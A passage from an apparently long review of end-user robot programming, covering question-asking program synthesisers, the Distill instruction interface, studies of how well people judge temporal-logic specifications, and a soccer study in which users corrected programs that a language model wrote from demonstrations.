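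If reviewers do have trouble noticing a missing condition, this matters because synthesisers that prefer short programs tend to leave conditions out. A question such as "should the blue mug move?" avoids the difficulty by giving the person an object to picture instead of an absent condition to notice.

### Choosing what to ask

A question about a scene is useful only if at least two candidate programs would handle that scene differently. Asking about another red mug is pointless, since all three programs would move it. A scene that candidates handle differently is called a distinguishing input. Software can find one by using a constraint solver to search for a scene and two consistent programs that treat it differently. If no such scene exists, the remaining programs all do the same thing and no more questions are needed.

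There are usually many distinguishing inputs, so the next step is to pick the one expected to eliminate the most. Ji and colleagues use a rule called minimax branch. For each question, they find the answer that would leave the most probability among the surviving candidates, then pick the question for which that probability is smallest. For the blue mug, the worst answer is "it should stay", which leaves 0.6. The red candle also leaves 0.6 at worst, so either question can come first.

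The choice of question matters more when there are more candidate programs. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, nine programs take two numbers, x and y, and return 0, x or y according to different rules. Asking for the right output when x is −1 and y is 1 eliminates at least five of the nine, whatever the answer. But if x is always 0 and y is never negative, no question can distinguish "return the smaller number" from "return 0".

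In *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020), Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues use information theory to derive a similar rule: ask the question whose answer is most uncertain. By the weights above, the blue mug has a 40% chance of moving and another red mug is certain to move, so the rule favours asking about the blue mug. The system in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) prioritises questions that favour highly ranked programs, and it can also ask about the program itself, such as whether a particular input should be used at all. For the mugs, that question would be "does colour matter?", which divides the three candidates exactly as the blue mug does but requires the person to think about the program's rule instead of an object.

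Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, and even the minimax rule is too slow if it has to consider every program. Ji and colleagues' tool, SampleSy, therefore applies the rule to a random sample of the consistent programs, which it draws while the user thinks about the previous question. Sampling 20 programs worked almost as well as sampling 5,000.

The tests of SampleSy covered 166 problems, 150 on manipulating text and 16 on repairing programs. SampleSy needed 3.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 when the software picked distinguishing questions at random. On the repair problems, the averages were 7.4 and 13.0. A variant that stops once it is confident enough needed 3.3 questions on average and returned a wrong program 0.6% of the time.

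When Ji and colleagues replaced the size-based weights in these experiments with equal ones, the average number of questions SampleSy asked rose only from 3.8 to 4.0. A system that keeps asking until one behaviour is left can therefore use crude weights, but one that outputs its top candidate without asking depends entirely on the weights to choose it.

### When people answer wrongly

Ji and colleagues' software always answered its own questions correctly. People make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the intended program.

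Barnaby and colleagues designed their tool, Socrates, to make the questions easier. It describes a situation in words and offers a few outcomes to choose from. For the mugs, it might ask the person to imagine a table with a blue mug and a red candle, and then to say whether only the mug, only the candle or neither should move. One such question separates all three programs. Socrates scores a question by the share of candidates that it is sure to eliminate:

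disambiguation power = 1 − (largest number of candidates that share an answer ÷ number of candidates)

The combined question scores 2/3, and asking about the blue mug alone scores 1/3. Socrates then subtracts a penalty for complexity, because a question that separates all the possibilities doesn't help if no one can understand it.

In a study with 18 computer science students, Barnaby and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with the usual kind, in which the user supplies the correct output for a given input. The students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1% of the usual ones, and took about the same time on both. The gap in accuracy was widest for photos, where the usual questions required students to pick out the right objects in a picture, and they often missed some.

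A typical task took four or five questions. If mistakes were independent, a person would answer four multiple-choice questions correctly about 61% of the time (0.885 to the fourth power), and four of the usual kind about 17% of the time. So even with the better format, a wrong answer would eliminate the intended program in many sessions. Accuracy could be lower for people without programming experience. This is a reason to let people take back an answer and read the final program, even after a series of questions.

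With a simulated user who made no mistakes, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks. Earlier tools found it in 76% to 86%. They failed mostly because they stopped asking questions once the remaining candidate programs agreed on a fixed collection of inputs, even though some of those candidates behaved differently on other inputs. A robot that checked candidate programs only against stored scenes would have the same weakness.

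Perception errors can also cause a system to reject the intended program after the user gives a correct answer. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a user who wants to crop photos to show people holding baseball bats. The user labels a picture correctly, but the image classifier misses one of the bats. The intended program then produces the wrong output for that picture, so an ordinary question-asking system discards that program. Their tool, SmartLabel, lets the classifier return a set of possible labels and discards a program only if none of those labels would make its output match the user's answer. It can also ask the user what an object is. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, with an average of 4.9 rounds of questions, while earlier methods found it in at most 65%.

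### Questions from robots

These tools all work on data or images, whereas the robot in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) asks about a task by performing it. From demonstrations of a task such as setting a dinner table, it assigns probabilities to many temporal-logic formulas, each a different account of what must happen and in what order. It then performs the task in a way that some likely formulas allow and others forbid, and asks whether the result was acceptable. This is reasonable for setting a table, but if a mistake could do damage, the robot would have to show the doubtful version in simulation.

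*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on detecting neglected aspects of a task, but the robot asks the person questions instead of requesting more demonstrations, and explains which aspects to pay attention to when answering. In two simulated robot-arm tasks and a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. The gains were largest when the robot could ask only a few questions.

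An instruction can narrow the set of possible programs before any questions are necessary. *A formal framework for combining natural instruction and demonstration for end-user programming* (Fritz and Gil, 2011) treats an instruction as a compact description of all the programs it could mean, and simulates those programs to find which ones match a demonstration. For example, a demonstration can show where mugs go without showing whether their colour matters. The instruction "Put the mugs away" doesn't specify the location, but it suggests that colour is irrelevant.

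### Distill: which parts of the instructions matter

Step-by-step instructions to robots are also ambiguous, in much the same way as demonstrations. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to deliver ibuprofen to a patient and then an X-ray file to a doctor. For each delivery, the nurse might want the robot itself to hand over the item, or might only care that the person ends up with it. The order of the deliveries might or might not matter. The two steps therefore fit eight possible intentions (2 × 2 × 2).

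Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, describe an interface that takes users through these choices. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the distillation of neural policies. It has five phases:

1. The user describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The user builds a list of steps from a fixed menu of actions.
3. The software removes steps that the robot could work out for itself. "Deliver the ibuprofen to the doctor" already implies picking it up and finding the doctor. The user can restore any step or remove more.
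4. For each remaining step, the user chooses between that exact action and its outcome.
5. The user groups the steps that can happen in any order.

The removed steps can do harm if they are left in the list. For example, if the list includes "go to room 1201" and the robot meets the patient in the corridor, the robot will still go to the room before coming back to deliver the medicine.

Li and Porfirio tested the interface online with 61 people. About half were given the goal of getting ibuprofen to the patient and the X-ray file to the doctor, and the others chose their own tasks. The software's filtering cut the lists by about half in both groups. Li and Porfirio then moved the objects to new places in the simulated hospital and used a planner to work out what the robot would do. Among participants whose instructions achieved the set goal, plans averaged 25.1 steps with the original lists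 and 17.8 with the versions from the fourth phase.

Participants sometimes disagreed with the software about which steps were essential. Of those who chose their own task, 40% restored at least one step that the software had removed. Some had reasons that a list of steps would not show. One participant wanted the patient to get the medicine before any files went to staff, although the assigned goal did not specify an order. Another wanted medication to go directly to the doctor "to avoid liability".

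Distill is much less effective at catching mistakes. With the set goal, 21 of 28 participants produced instructions that achieved both deliveries, five produced instructions that achieved only one, and two produced instructions that achieved neither. These numbers did not change after participants reviewed the filtered steps. The review page let them restore or drop steps, but to add a forgotten one they had to go back to an earlier page, which some found awkward. Li and Porfirio acknowledge that if a user enters a wrong step, the software may carry it through without flagging it. The study also did not use a physical robot.

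### Intentions outside the set

Questions can only distinguish between candidate programs that the DSL contains. Socrates' perfect score depended on Barnaby and colleagues making sure that the intended program was always among the candidates. A person teaching a robot cannot be sure of that. One participant in the Distill study could not express their task with the actions on the menu, and another wanted to tell the robot what to do if circumstances changed, which a fixed list of steps does not allow.

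In the mug example, the software can settle on the wrong program without anyone noticing. Suppose the person wants to clear away everything that is a mug or red. The DSL has no "or", so no program in it can express this goal. The person answers that the blue mug should move, which leaves "move every mug" as the only candidate, and the software stops asking. Every answer was correct and the remaining program fits them all, but the robot will leave the red candle on the table.

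If the software had asked about the candle anyway, the answer would have eliminated the last candidate program. An empty set of candidates reveals a problem before the robot moves, although it doesn't show whether the person made a mistake or the language lacks a word. A system that minimises the number of questions will never ask this one, because by its own weights only one program remains, and that program already predicts the answer.

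## How well people judge what a formal specification allows

Someone still has to decide whether the rule the software infers is right, even if the software asks questions first. Researchers have studied this judgement most closely for rules in temporal logic. Unlike a task program, which lists the robot's steps, a temporal-logic formula describes which runs are acceptable and leaves the steps to a planner. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the formula permits any run they would not want.

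### Temporal logic in brief

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the mug is on the shelf". It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. Here are four formulas for robots, with words in place of the usual symbols:

```
always (not touching a person)
eventually (mug on shelf)
(at the dock) until (battery full)
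always (pickup implies eventually deliver)
```

The first formula holds if the robot never touches anyone during the run. The second holds if the mug is on the shelf at least once, even if the robot later knocks it off. The third holds if the battery becomes full at some point and the robot is at the dock at every moment before then. The last, an example from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), holds if a delivery eventually follows each pickup.

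Signal temporal logic, or STL, extends this to measured quantities and time limits, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains. The formula `always[a,b] (distance > 1)` holds at time t if the distance exceeds 1 at every moment between t + a and t + b. With `eventually[a,b]` instead, the distance has to exceed 1 at only one moment in that interval.

Software can learn these formulas from recordings, and planners can turn them into movements. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes an LTL formula as distinguishing the desired behaviours of a robot from the unwanted ones, which is what a person teaching a task wants to express. Many researchers also think that people can read the result, since every symbol and number in a formula stands for something, unlike the weights of a neural network. Here is a learned formula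 that Siu and colleagues quote from another group's work as a simple case, again with words for symbols:

```
(always[470,491] (z < 1.69)  and  always[473,490] (vy >= 3.31))
or
(not always[470,491] (z < 1.69)  and  eventually[473,491] (y < 10.54))
```

The meaning is exact, but it takes some work to say what a machine obeying this rule might do.

The literature contains little evidence that people can judge what a formal specification allows. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, but none had tested the claim on outsiders. Three cited research on people to support it, but none used that research in its method. The search was a single query on one database, Web of Science, so it will have missed some papers, but finding no such tests in 25 papers suggests that they were at least rare.

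### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and others came from formal-methods research groups that the team had emailed. Participants earned $5 plus $0.67 for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best scores.

Each problem showed a grid with a blue team, a flag, a home region and sometimes red opponents, who never moved. Blue won by fetching the flag and bringing it home without running into red. Next to the grid was an STL specification for blue's movements. Participants had three possible answers:

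- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

After a tutorial with practice questions, each person judged 30 problems from a set of 60. The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English version, and a decision tree. They contained between 17 and 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that this is equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text and is much shorter than the rules of any real system.

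On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Someone who correctly rejected a specification but picked the wrong reason got no credit. A robot's owner who did the same would still have stopped a bad program. The share of correct accept-or-reject decisions was therefore at least 45% and probably higher.

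### The bias towards approval

Participants tended to approve the specifications they were shown, including ones under which the robot could fail. They judged valid specifications correctly significantly more often than not (Cohen's d = 0.82), but misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose significantly more often than not (d = −1.12). Both effects were large by the conventional threshold of 0.8.

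Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would produce the observed pattern. Finding one winning plan barely supports the claim that every permitted plan wins, whereas a single losing plan would refute it. They also cite older psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort.

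The same habit would lead a reviewer to miss the mug error. A person who reads "move every red object" and pictures the table from the demonstration will see two red mugs go to the shelf, as intended, and may not consider other scenes.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were highly confident, and about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong, so their confidence gave hardly any indication of whether they had judged a specification correctly. The other 49 were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Siu and colleagues add that people who work on formal methods seldom check specifications by hand, and that training in auditing or quality assurance might suit the task better.

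Changing the format did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English version and several said that it helped to see the meaning of the symbols spelled out. This suggests that translating a formula into English is not enough. It removes the unfamiliar notation, but readers must still work out everything that the rule permits, which is the hard part. The length and nesting of a specification made no significant difference either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on the complicated ones.

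### Making people construct examples

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them look for more might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid.

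A control group of 17 judged whether specifications were valid without having to draw paths. In the other two groups, participants had to draw three paths that obeyed the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, the software checked each path against the specification and rejected those that broke it. The other group got no such feedback. Four more participants thought aloud as they worked and are not included in the statistics.

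| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy averaged 65% ± 15%, and every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The differences between the groups were not significant, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time taken.

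Drawing paths may still help. After exclusions, each group had 13 to 15 people, and by a rough calculation from the published averages, the true effect of drawing with feedback could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. The averages also leave out eight people who, by the researchers' criteria, had given up, so the 65% figure describes only people who kept trying. Robot owners will sometimes give up too.

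The paths people drew help to explain the errors. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification, some by a single time step and others by ignoring whole clauses. People who drew legal paths were more likely to answer correctly when the specification was valid, but more likely to answer wrongly when it was invalid. Presumably the people who drew legal paths but answered wrongly understood the formula well enough to find three legal paths that won, and took them as proof that it was valid. The exercise may have encouraged this, because anyone leaning towards "valid" was asked for winning examples.

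One participant described a better method, which was to imagine the robot trying to get tagged and check whether the rules would let it. If they wouldn't, the only thing left to check was whether the robot could still fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such edge cases, or having software generate them, much as model checkers already do.

The bias towards approval did not clearly recur. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. In the groups that drew paths, this could be because approving a specification required drawing three paths and rejecting it required only one, but that doesn't explain the control group. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from the 2023 experiment.

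The two studies differ too much for their averages, 45% and 65%, to show an improvement. The earlier study offered three answer choices and the later one offered two, which alone raises the expected score from guessing by 17 points. The later study also used a different game and longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols), and excluded people who gave up. In both studies, even people who had just completed a tutorial on the notation made too many errors for a single reviewer's approval to be reliable.

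### Misreadings of single operators

Some errors come from misunderstanding a single word in a formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) at a colloquium and made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they asked students and researchers to translate formulas into English and English into formulas, and to decide whether a given run satisfied a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, repeated the exercise with new groups, mostly using a version of LTL for runs that end, as most robot tasks do.

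| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 respondents from a specialist symposium and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| 31 engineering students before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. But in every group, people made more errors writing formulas than reading them. This favours having software write the rule and a person review it. Validation also proved much harder than reading. Most people with some training could paraphrase a short formula, but far fewer could reliably tell what a specification would let a robot do.

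"Until" caused the most trouble for readers. In ordinary English, "the robot stays at the dock until the battery is full" can be true even if the charger is broken and the robot waits forever. The LTL version is false in that case because it requires the battery to become full. Half of the 57 students missed this requirement, as did nine of the 11 who were thinking aloud and two of the researchers.

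The other common misreading of "until" is more dangerous for a robot. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most English speakers would expect the motor to stop there. The formula `on until destination` only requires the motor to be on beforehand, so it permits the robot to drive past the destination. A reviewer who reads the formula as English will approve it, and the planner can then leave the motor running.

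People also read formulas as if they contained an "always" that was not there. The formula `carrying implies slow` constrains only the first moment of a run. Constraining the whole run requires `always (carrying implies slow)`. People may overlook a missing "always" as easily as a missing `is_red`.

Experts also made a characteristic error when writing formulas. To express that something happens exactly once, several wrote the equivalent of "eventually it happens, and after that it never happens again". A robot told to ring a doorbell this way could ring it twenty times, as long as it eventually stopped. Greenman and colleagues found the same error in a published robotics paper.

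Familiar names may make such errors more likely. Siu and colleagues report that, in earlier studies by Vinter, computer scientists trained in the specification language Z slipped into everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. Predicates such as `is_mug` and `dirty` are meant to make a program easy to read, but they may also lead a reader to reason about mugs and dirt instead of about the rule.

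### Breaking a formula into named parts

Translating a specification into English made no clear difference, but reorganising it might. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, compared ordinary formulas with a hierarchical version. One of their tasks is to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. The ordinary formula amounts to this:

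```
eventually (pick circle and eventually place circle)
and eventually (pick diamond and eventually place diamond)
and eventually (pick star and eventually place star)
and eventually (pick heart and eventually place heart)
and (not pick diamond) until place circle
and (not pick star) until place circle
and (not pick heart) until place diamond
and (not pick heart) until place star
```

A reader has to reconstruct the order from the last four lines. The hierarchical version defines three subtasks and puts the order in one line above them:

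```
eventually (A and eventually (B and eventually C))
A: eventually (pick circle and eventually place circle)
B: eventually (pick diamond and eventually place diamond)
   and eventually (pick star and eventually place star)
C: eventually (pick heart and eventually place heart)
```

Luo and Liu recruited 25 people online, all with a background in science or engineering, and gave them an introduction to LTL. For each of eight formulas, participants had to choose which of four plain-English descriptions matched it. With ordinary formulas, they chose correctly 65.0% of the time and took 78.3 seconds on average. With hierarchical ones, they chose correctly 86.3% of the time and took 47.1 seconds. Given both versions of a task, they preferred the hierarchical one in 73% of cases. The exception was a task with simple ordering rules, for which the ordinary formula was good enough.

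The gap is large, but the evidence for it is limited. Luo and Liu give results for only 20 people, after dropping five whose accuracy was low. They report no test of statistical significance. Picking one description out of four is also easier than deciding whether a rule permits anything unwanted.

The two versions also don't mean quite the same thing, as Luo and Liu acknowledge. Under the ordinary formula, the robot may not pick up the diamond before it has placed the circle. Under the hierarchical rules, a subtask may begin early as long as it does not finish before the one that precedes it, so a robot that can carry two objects could pick up the diamond first. Many readers would take "A, then B" to rule this out, and a question about the general description of the task would not reveal the misunderstanding. A layout that is easier to read could therefore make people faster and more confident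 without making them notice what the rule permits.

### Work since 2024

Neither capture-the-flag study appears to have a direct replication from 2025 or 2026. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (November 2026) still calls temporal logic "compact and interpretable", but acknowledges that non-experts are prone to errors when writing it.

Much recent work tries to spare people from reading formulas. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) proposes a way for users to check and correct specifications without seeing the formal syntax. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain which part of the original request each part of a formula corresponds to, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Both ideas are reasonable, but they may not help, since the English format in the 2023 experiment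 also looked reasonable before its effect was measured.

Prasad and colleagues tested an alternative on people. In their system, PICK, a language model proposes several formulas for a request in English, and the software adds variants that contain common misreadings, such as the two versions of "until". PICK then generates runs that one candidate allows and another forbids, and the person classifies each run as acceptable or not. This continues until at most one candidate is left. If none is left, the system reports a problem. Participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 classifications for three candidates and 13 for nine. Like the question about the blue mug, PICK replaces a judgement about all runs with several judgements about single runs, which people find easier.

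The alternative is to teach people to read formulas better. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor that builds its exercises from the catalogue of misreadings. That makes sense for engineers who work with LTL regularly, but few people would take a logic course to use a household robot.

### Would real reviewers do better?

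These results may not carry over to real workplaces, because the experiments put strangers in front of an artificial game for less than an hour. A nurse or a warehouse manager knows the workplace, has seen what goes wrong there, and will suffer the consequences of a bad approval. Siu and colleagues accept much of this and decline to apply their figures to real robot validation. Their participants didn't know how often specifications in the game were faulty, and lost only a small payment when they were wrong. The studies also included few expert reviewers, 13 in the first and seven in the second.

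But the games were easier than real work in several ways. The opponents never moved, the specifications were short, and the instructions stated exactly what counted as winning. A real reviewer has to compare the specification with what they want, which they may never have put into words. The experts who took part did only slightly better than the novices, and the reviewer for a household robot would realistically be a novice.

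A more serious doubt is whether results about temporal logic apply to task programs at all. In the games, the starting position was fixed and the participant had to consider every path that the rule allowed. A task program normally fixes what the robot does in each scene, so the reviewer has to consider different scenes instead. That may well be easier, because imagining a red candle takes less effort than searching a grid for a path that satisfies nested time limits. But the reviewer must still judge all cases, and a person who checks one familiar case and stops will make the same mistake. The figures of 45% and 65% are therefore poor estimates of how well people review robot programs. The tendency to stop at one success is more likely to apply to task programs, and experiments with interfaces that let users correct programs are a more direct test.

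### How many errors a review removes

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a review improves the programs that pass it. Let w be the share of programs that are wrong, c the share of wrong programs that the reviewer catches, and r the share of good programs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

share of approved programs that are wrong = w(1 − c) ÷ [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − r)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 programs are wrong, and that the reviewer catches half of these and rejects 20% of the good ones. The reviewer then approves 10 wrong programs and 64 good ones. Review has reduced the error rate from 20% to about 13.5% (10 of the 74 approved), but the reviewer has also rejected 16 good programs.

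Other invented reviewers, working on the same 100 programs, show why a bias towards approval matters:

| Reviewer | Wrong programs caught | Good programs rejected | Correct verdicts | Approved programs still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Leans towards approval | 20% | 5% | 80% | 17.4% |
| The illustration above | 50% | 20% | 74% | 13.5% |
| Looks hard for failures | 80% | 20% | 80% | 5.9% |
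| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

Three of these reviewers judge programs correctly 80% of the time, yet the share of wrong programs among those they approve ranges from 5.9% to 20%. When most programs are good, a reviewer who approves nearly everything can have high accuracy but catch almost no faulty programs. Studies should therefore report how many faulty programs reviewers caught, separately from overall accuracy.

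A second reviewer with the same rates as in the illustration would lower the 13.5% to about 8.9% if the two made mistakes independently. But if both check whether the program works in the scene they remember from the demonstration, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the reduction will be smaller.

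## What happens when users inspect and correct a learned program

In the temporal-logic experiments, people could only accept or reject a rule. Someone teaching a robot can usually also watch the program run, change it and watch it again. This gives them more chances to notice a mistake. But their change may not fix the mistake, and it may break a part of the program that was correct.

The soccer study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole cycle, because the same people taught a task, reviewed the resulting program and corrected it.

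### Correcting a soccer tactic

Kim and colleagues recruited 20 people who had played competitive soccer and had no programming background. Each person taught one of three tactics, such as luring a defender away from a teammate, while the other players followed a script. Before teaching, participants read the rubric they would later use to score the program, so that their demonstrations would cover everything on it. They then recorded two narrated demonstrations, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote a program from them.

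Participants first reviewed the flow diagram. They could click on its boxes (actions) and arrows (conditions), say what was wrong with them, and have the model rewrite the program once. Then they watched three narrated runs in simulation. If they still saw a problem, they watched a fourth run and could give one more correction. Sixteen participants gave one correction, three gave two, and one gave none.

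Participants scored correctness by watching three runs and giving each rubric requirement 0, 1 or 2 points. They also sketched the decision flow they had in mind and compared it with the system's diagrams. The completeness score is presumably based on this comparison. The first version of the program averaged 70% for correctness and 77% for completeness, with large differences between participants.

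After correction, completeness rose by an average of 16.7 points among 12 participants (p = 0.03). Correctness rose by an average of 6.9 points among 18 participants (p = 0.10), which could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons leave out some of the 20 participants, presumably because their programs already had full scores. If the two programs missing from the correctness comparison didn't change, average correctness after correction was about 76%.

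Even the gain in completeness is uncertain. The paper reports the standard deviation of the gain as 36.5 points in one place and 18.5 in another. The 18.5 is probably an error, since it matches the median. Using 36.5, a rough 95% interval for the average gain runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 40.

It makes sense that completeness improved more than correctness. A user who sees that the diagram lacks a branch for passing can ask for one, and the next diagram will probably contain it. But the player may still pass too late or run to the wrong place first. Participants thought the programs had improved. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the diagram reflected their intent rose from 4.7 to 5.4. Their agreement that the program was accurate enough to teach someone else rose from 3.5 to 4.6, still close to the middle of the scale.

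### A condition that nobody said aloud

One fault in the soccer programs shows how the model can lose a condition between the demonstration and the program. A participant moved to the side of the field, staying near the teammate who had the ball, and explained that moving there would lure the opponent away. The model followed the words and missed what the movement implied:

```
demonstrated:  move to the side of the field, close to the teammate
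learned:       move to the side of the field
```

The learned version allowed any position on that side, including one near the goal and far from the teammate. The fault is a missing condition, as in a mug program that lacks `is_red`, and nothing shown in the diagram is wrong.

A simulated run can reveal the absence, but only if the player happens to go somewhere unsuitable. The program picks a position at random from those it allows. If half of these are close enough to the teammate, all three runs will look right one time in eight. If four fifths are close enough, all three will look right about half the time, and the user will have no reason to object.

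Participants who explained their actions more fully tended to get better programs. Ten participants had programs that scored above 80% on at least one measure, and nine of them had stated the purpose of their actions. Seven had also described what to do if things went differently, such as passing when a shot was blocked. Among the other ten, three gave no reasons and four covered only one outcome. This comparison was made after the fact, so it can't show that explaining caused the better scores, but it fits the example of the lost condition. A system could ask "why there?" during the demonstration instead of leaving the user to discover the gap later.

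### Why seven participants got no further

Seven of the 20 participants improved neither score. Kim and colleagues trace this to three causes, which overlapped for at least one person.

In four cases the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never became true. For example, the program for luring a defender waits until there is a clear lane to the teammate or the goal. If its definition of "clear" is too strict, the player stands still. The user could see that something was wrong, but the system narrated the program's logic without reporting which condition was blocking it. Conditions with several parts were particularly hard to debug. A message such as "waiting for a passing lane at least two metres wide" would have given the user something to correct.

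Two participants wanted to change the curve of a player's run. The DSL had functions only for the most direct path, and Kim and colleagues did not let the model write new ones, so no correction could have worked, however clearly the user phrased it.

In two other cases, the repair damaged the program. To save time, Kim and colleagues did not give the model the original videos when it repaired a program after the simulated runs. The participants spoke as if the system still remembered their teaching, and the model deleted branches they wanted to keep. One of them ended a comment with "Okay, we can stop here", which the model treated as an instruction about the tactic, and it cut the program short.

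These failures were hard to predict from participants' opinions of the interface. Eighteen of the 20 participants said that correcting the system was easy, and all 20 found the narrated runs easy to follow. However, four had trouble telling what the parts of the diagram meant, and five said that the diagram became hard to read as it grew, often because it contained redundant boxes and arrows. Kim and colleagues point out that relying on the runs alone would not solve this, because users would have to watch enough runs to cover every branch.

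### What the soccer study leaves open

Kim and colleagues compared each program before and after correction. They had no group that worked without the diagram, and they did not measure the effects of the diagram and the simulated runs separately, so the gain in completeness could have come mostly from either one. They also had no group in which the model rewrote the program without feedback. Language models often improve code on a second attempt, so part of the gain might not depend on the user.

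The participants also scored their own programs and knew which version included their corrections, which could have raised the second score. Self-scoring could also have hidden faults they had not noticed, since a person who forgets that the player should stay near the teammate will not take off points when the program leaves that out. Independent judges who had the participant's sketch would have been a better check.

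In other respects, the study's conditions were harder than those of real use. Participants could correct the program at most twice, and they had to stick to the tactic they had first demonstrated even if they thought of a better one. GPT-5 mini was also a small model. A stronger one might have picked up more from the videos, but it would not have helped with a missing function or a video it never received.

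### Seeing what a robot has learned

About a decade earlier, Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations*, tested inspection and editing on a real two-armed robot. The user moves the arms by hand and says "save pose" at each important position. The software stores the position relative to the nearest object if the gripper is close enough to one, and otherwise relative to the robot. An on-screen 3D view shows the saved positions as small grippers, with an arrow from each to the object it depends on. The user can drag a position, delete it or attach it to a different object.

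The rule about the nearest object can produce a program that doesn't do what the user wants. Suppose someone moves a plate to a fixed spot near where it started. The software may store the target as "30 centimetres to the left of where the plate was". That reproduces the demonstration perfectly, but if the plate starts somewhere else, the robot will put it down in the wrong place.

Ten novices, all aged 19 to 26, each taught the robot to move a sponge, to pick up a plate with both arms and to drop three blocks into a box. They could work on each task until they were satisfied, and all ten got all three to work. One of the researchers then ran every action in five new arrangements of the objects:

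| Task | Novices' actions (average successes out of 5) | An expert's actions (successes out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the sponge | 4.0 | 4 |
| Pick up the plate | 2.8 | 5 |
| Drop blocks into the box | 3.9 | 4 |

The novices' actions, which had all worked at least once, succeeded in 107 of 150 new trials, or 71%. One participant's plate action failed all five times. The most common reason for failure was that a position depended on the wrong object. An arrow on the screen showed this mistake and participants could correct it from a menu, but they had tried their actions in only one arrangement, where everything worked. Alexandrova and colleagues had not told them to plan for other arrangements, so a warning might have helped. But stopping after one success also seems to have misled people in the first capture-the-flag experiment.

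Participants used the 3D view more than any of the editing tools. Alexandrova and colleagues conclude that the view helped mainly by showing people how the robot represents an action, which led to better demonstrations. For example, someone who wanted a fixed position could keep the gripper well away from all objects. This explanation is plausible, but the study had no group without the view, so the evidence is how often people used each feature and how useful they said it was. If the explanation is right, an interface can prevent mistakes that users would not have found by reviewing the finished program.

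### Looking inside the search

In *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let users see the candidates that a synthesiser had tried and rejected, whereas the soccer players and the robot's users saw only the final program. The programs were regular expressions, which users specified by giving strings that the pattern should accept or reject.

The interface had three views of the search. A line chart showed how many of the user's examples each candidate satisfied. A second view listed a sample of candidates and showed which examples each got right or wrong. The third was a tree of partial programs, in which a branch such as "one thing followed by another" contained all the candidates of that form. Users could tell the synthesiser to try a branch first or never to try it again.

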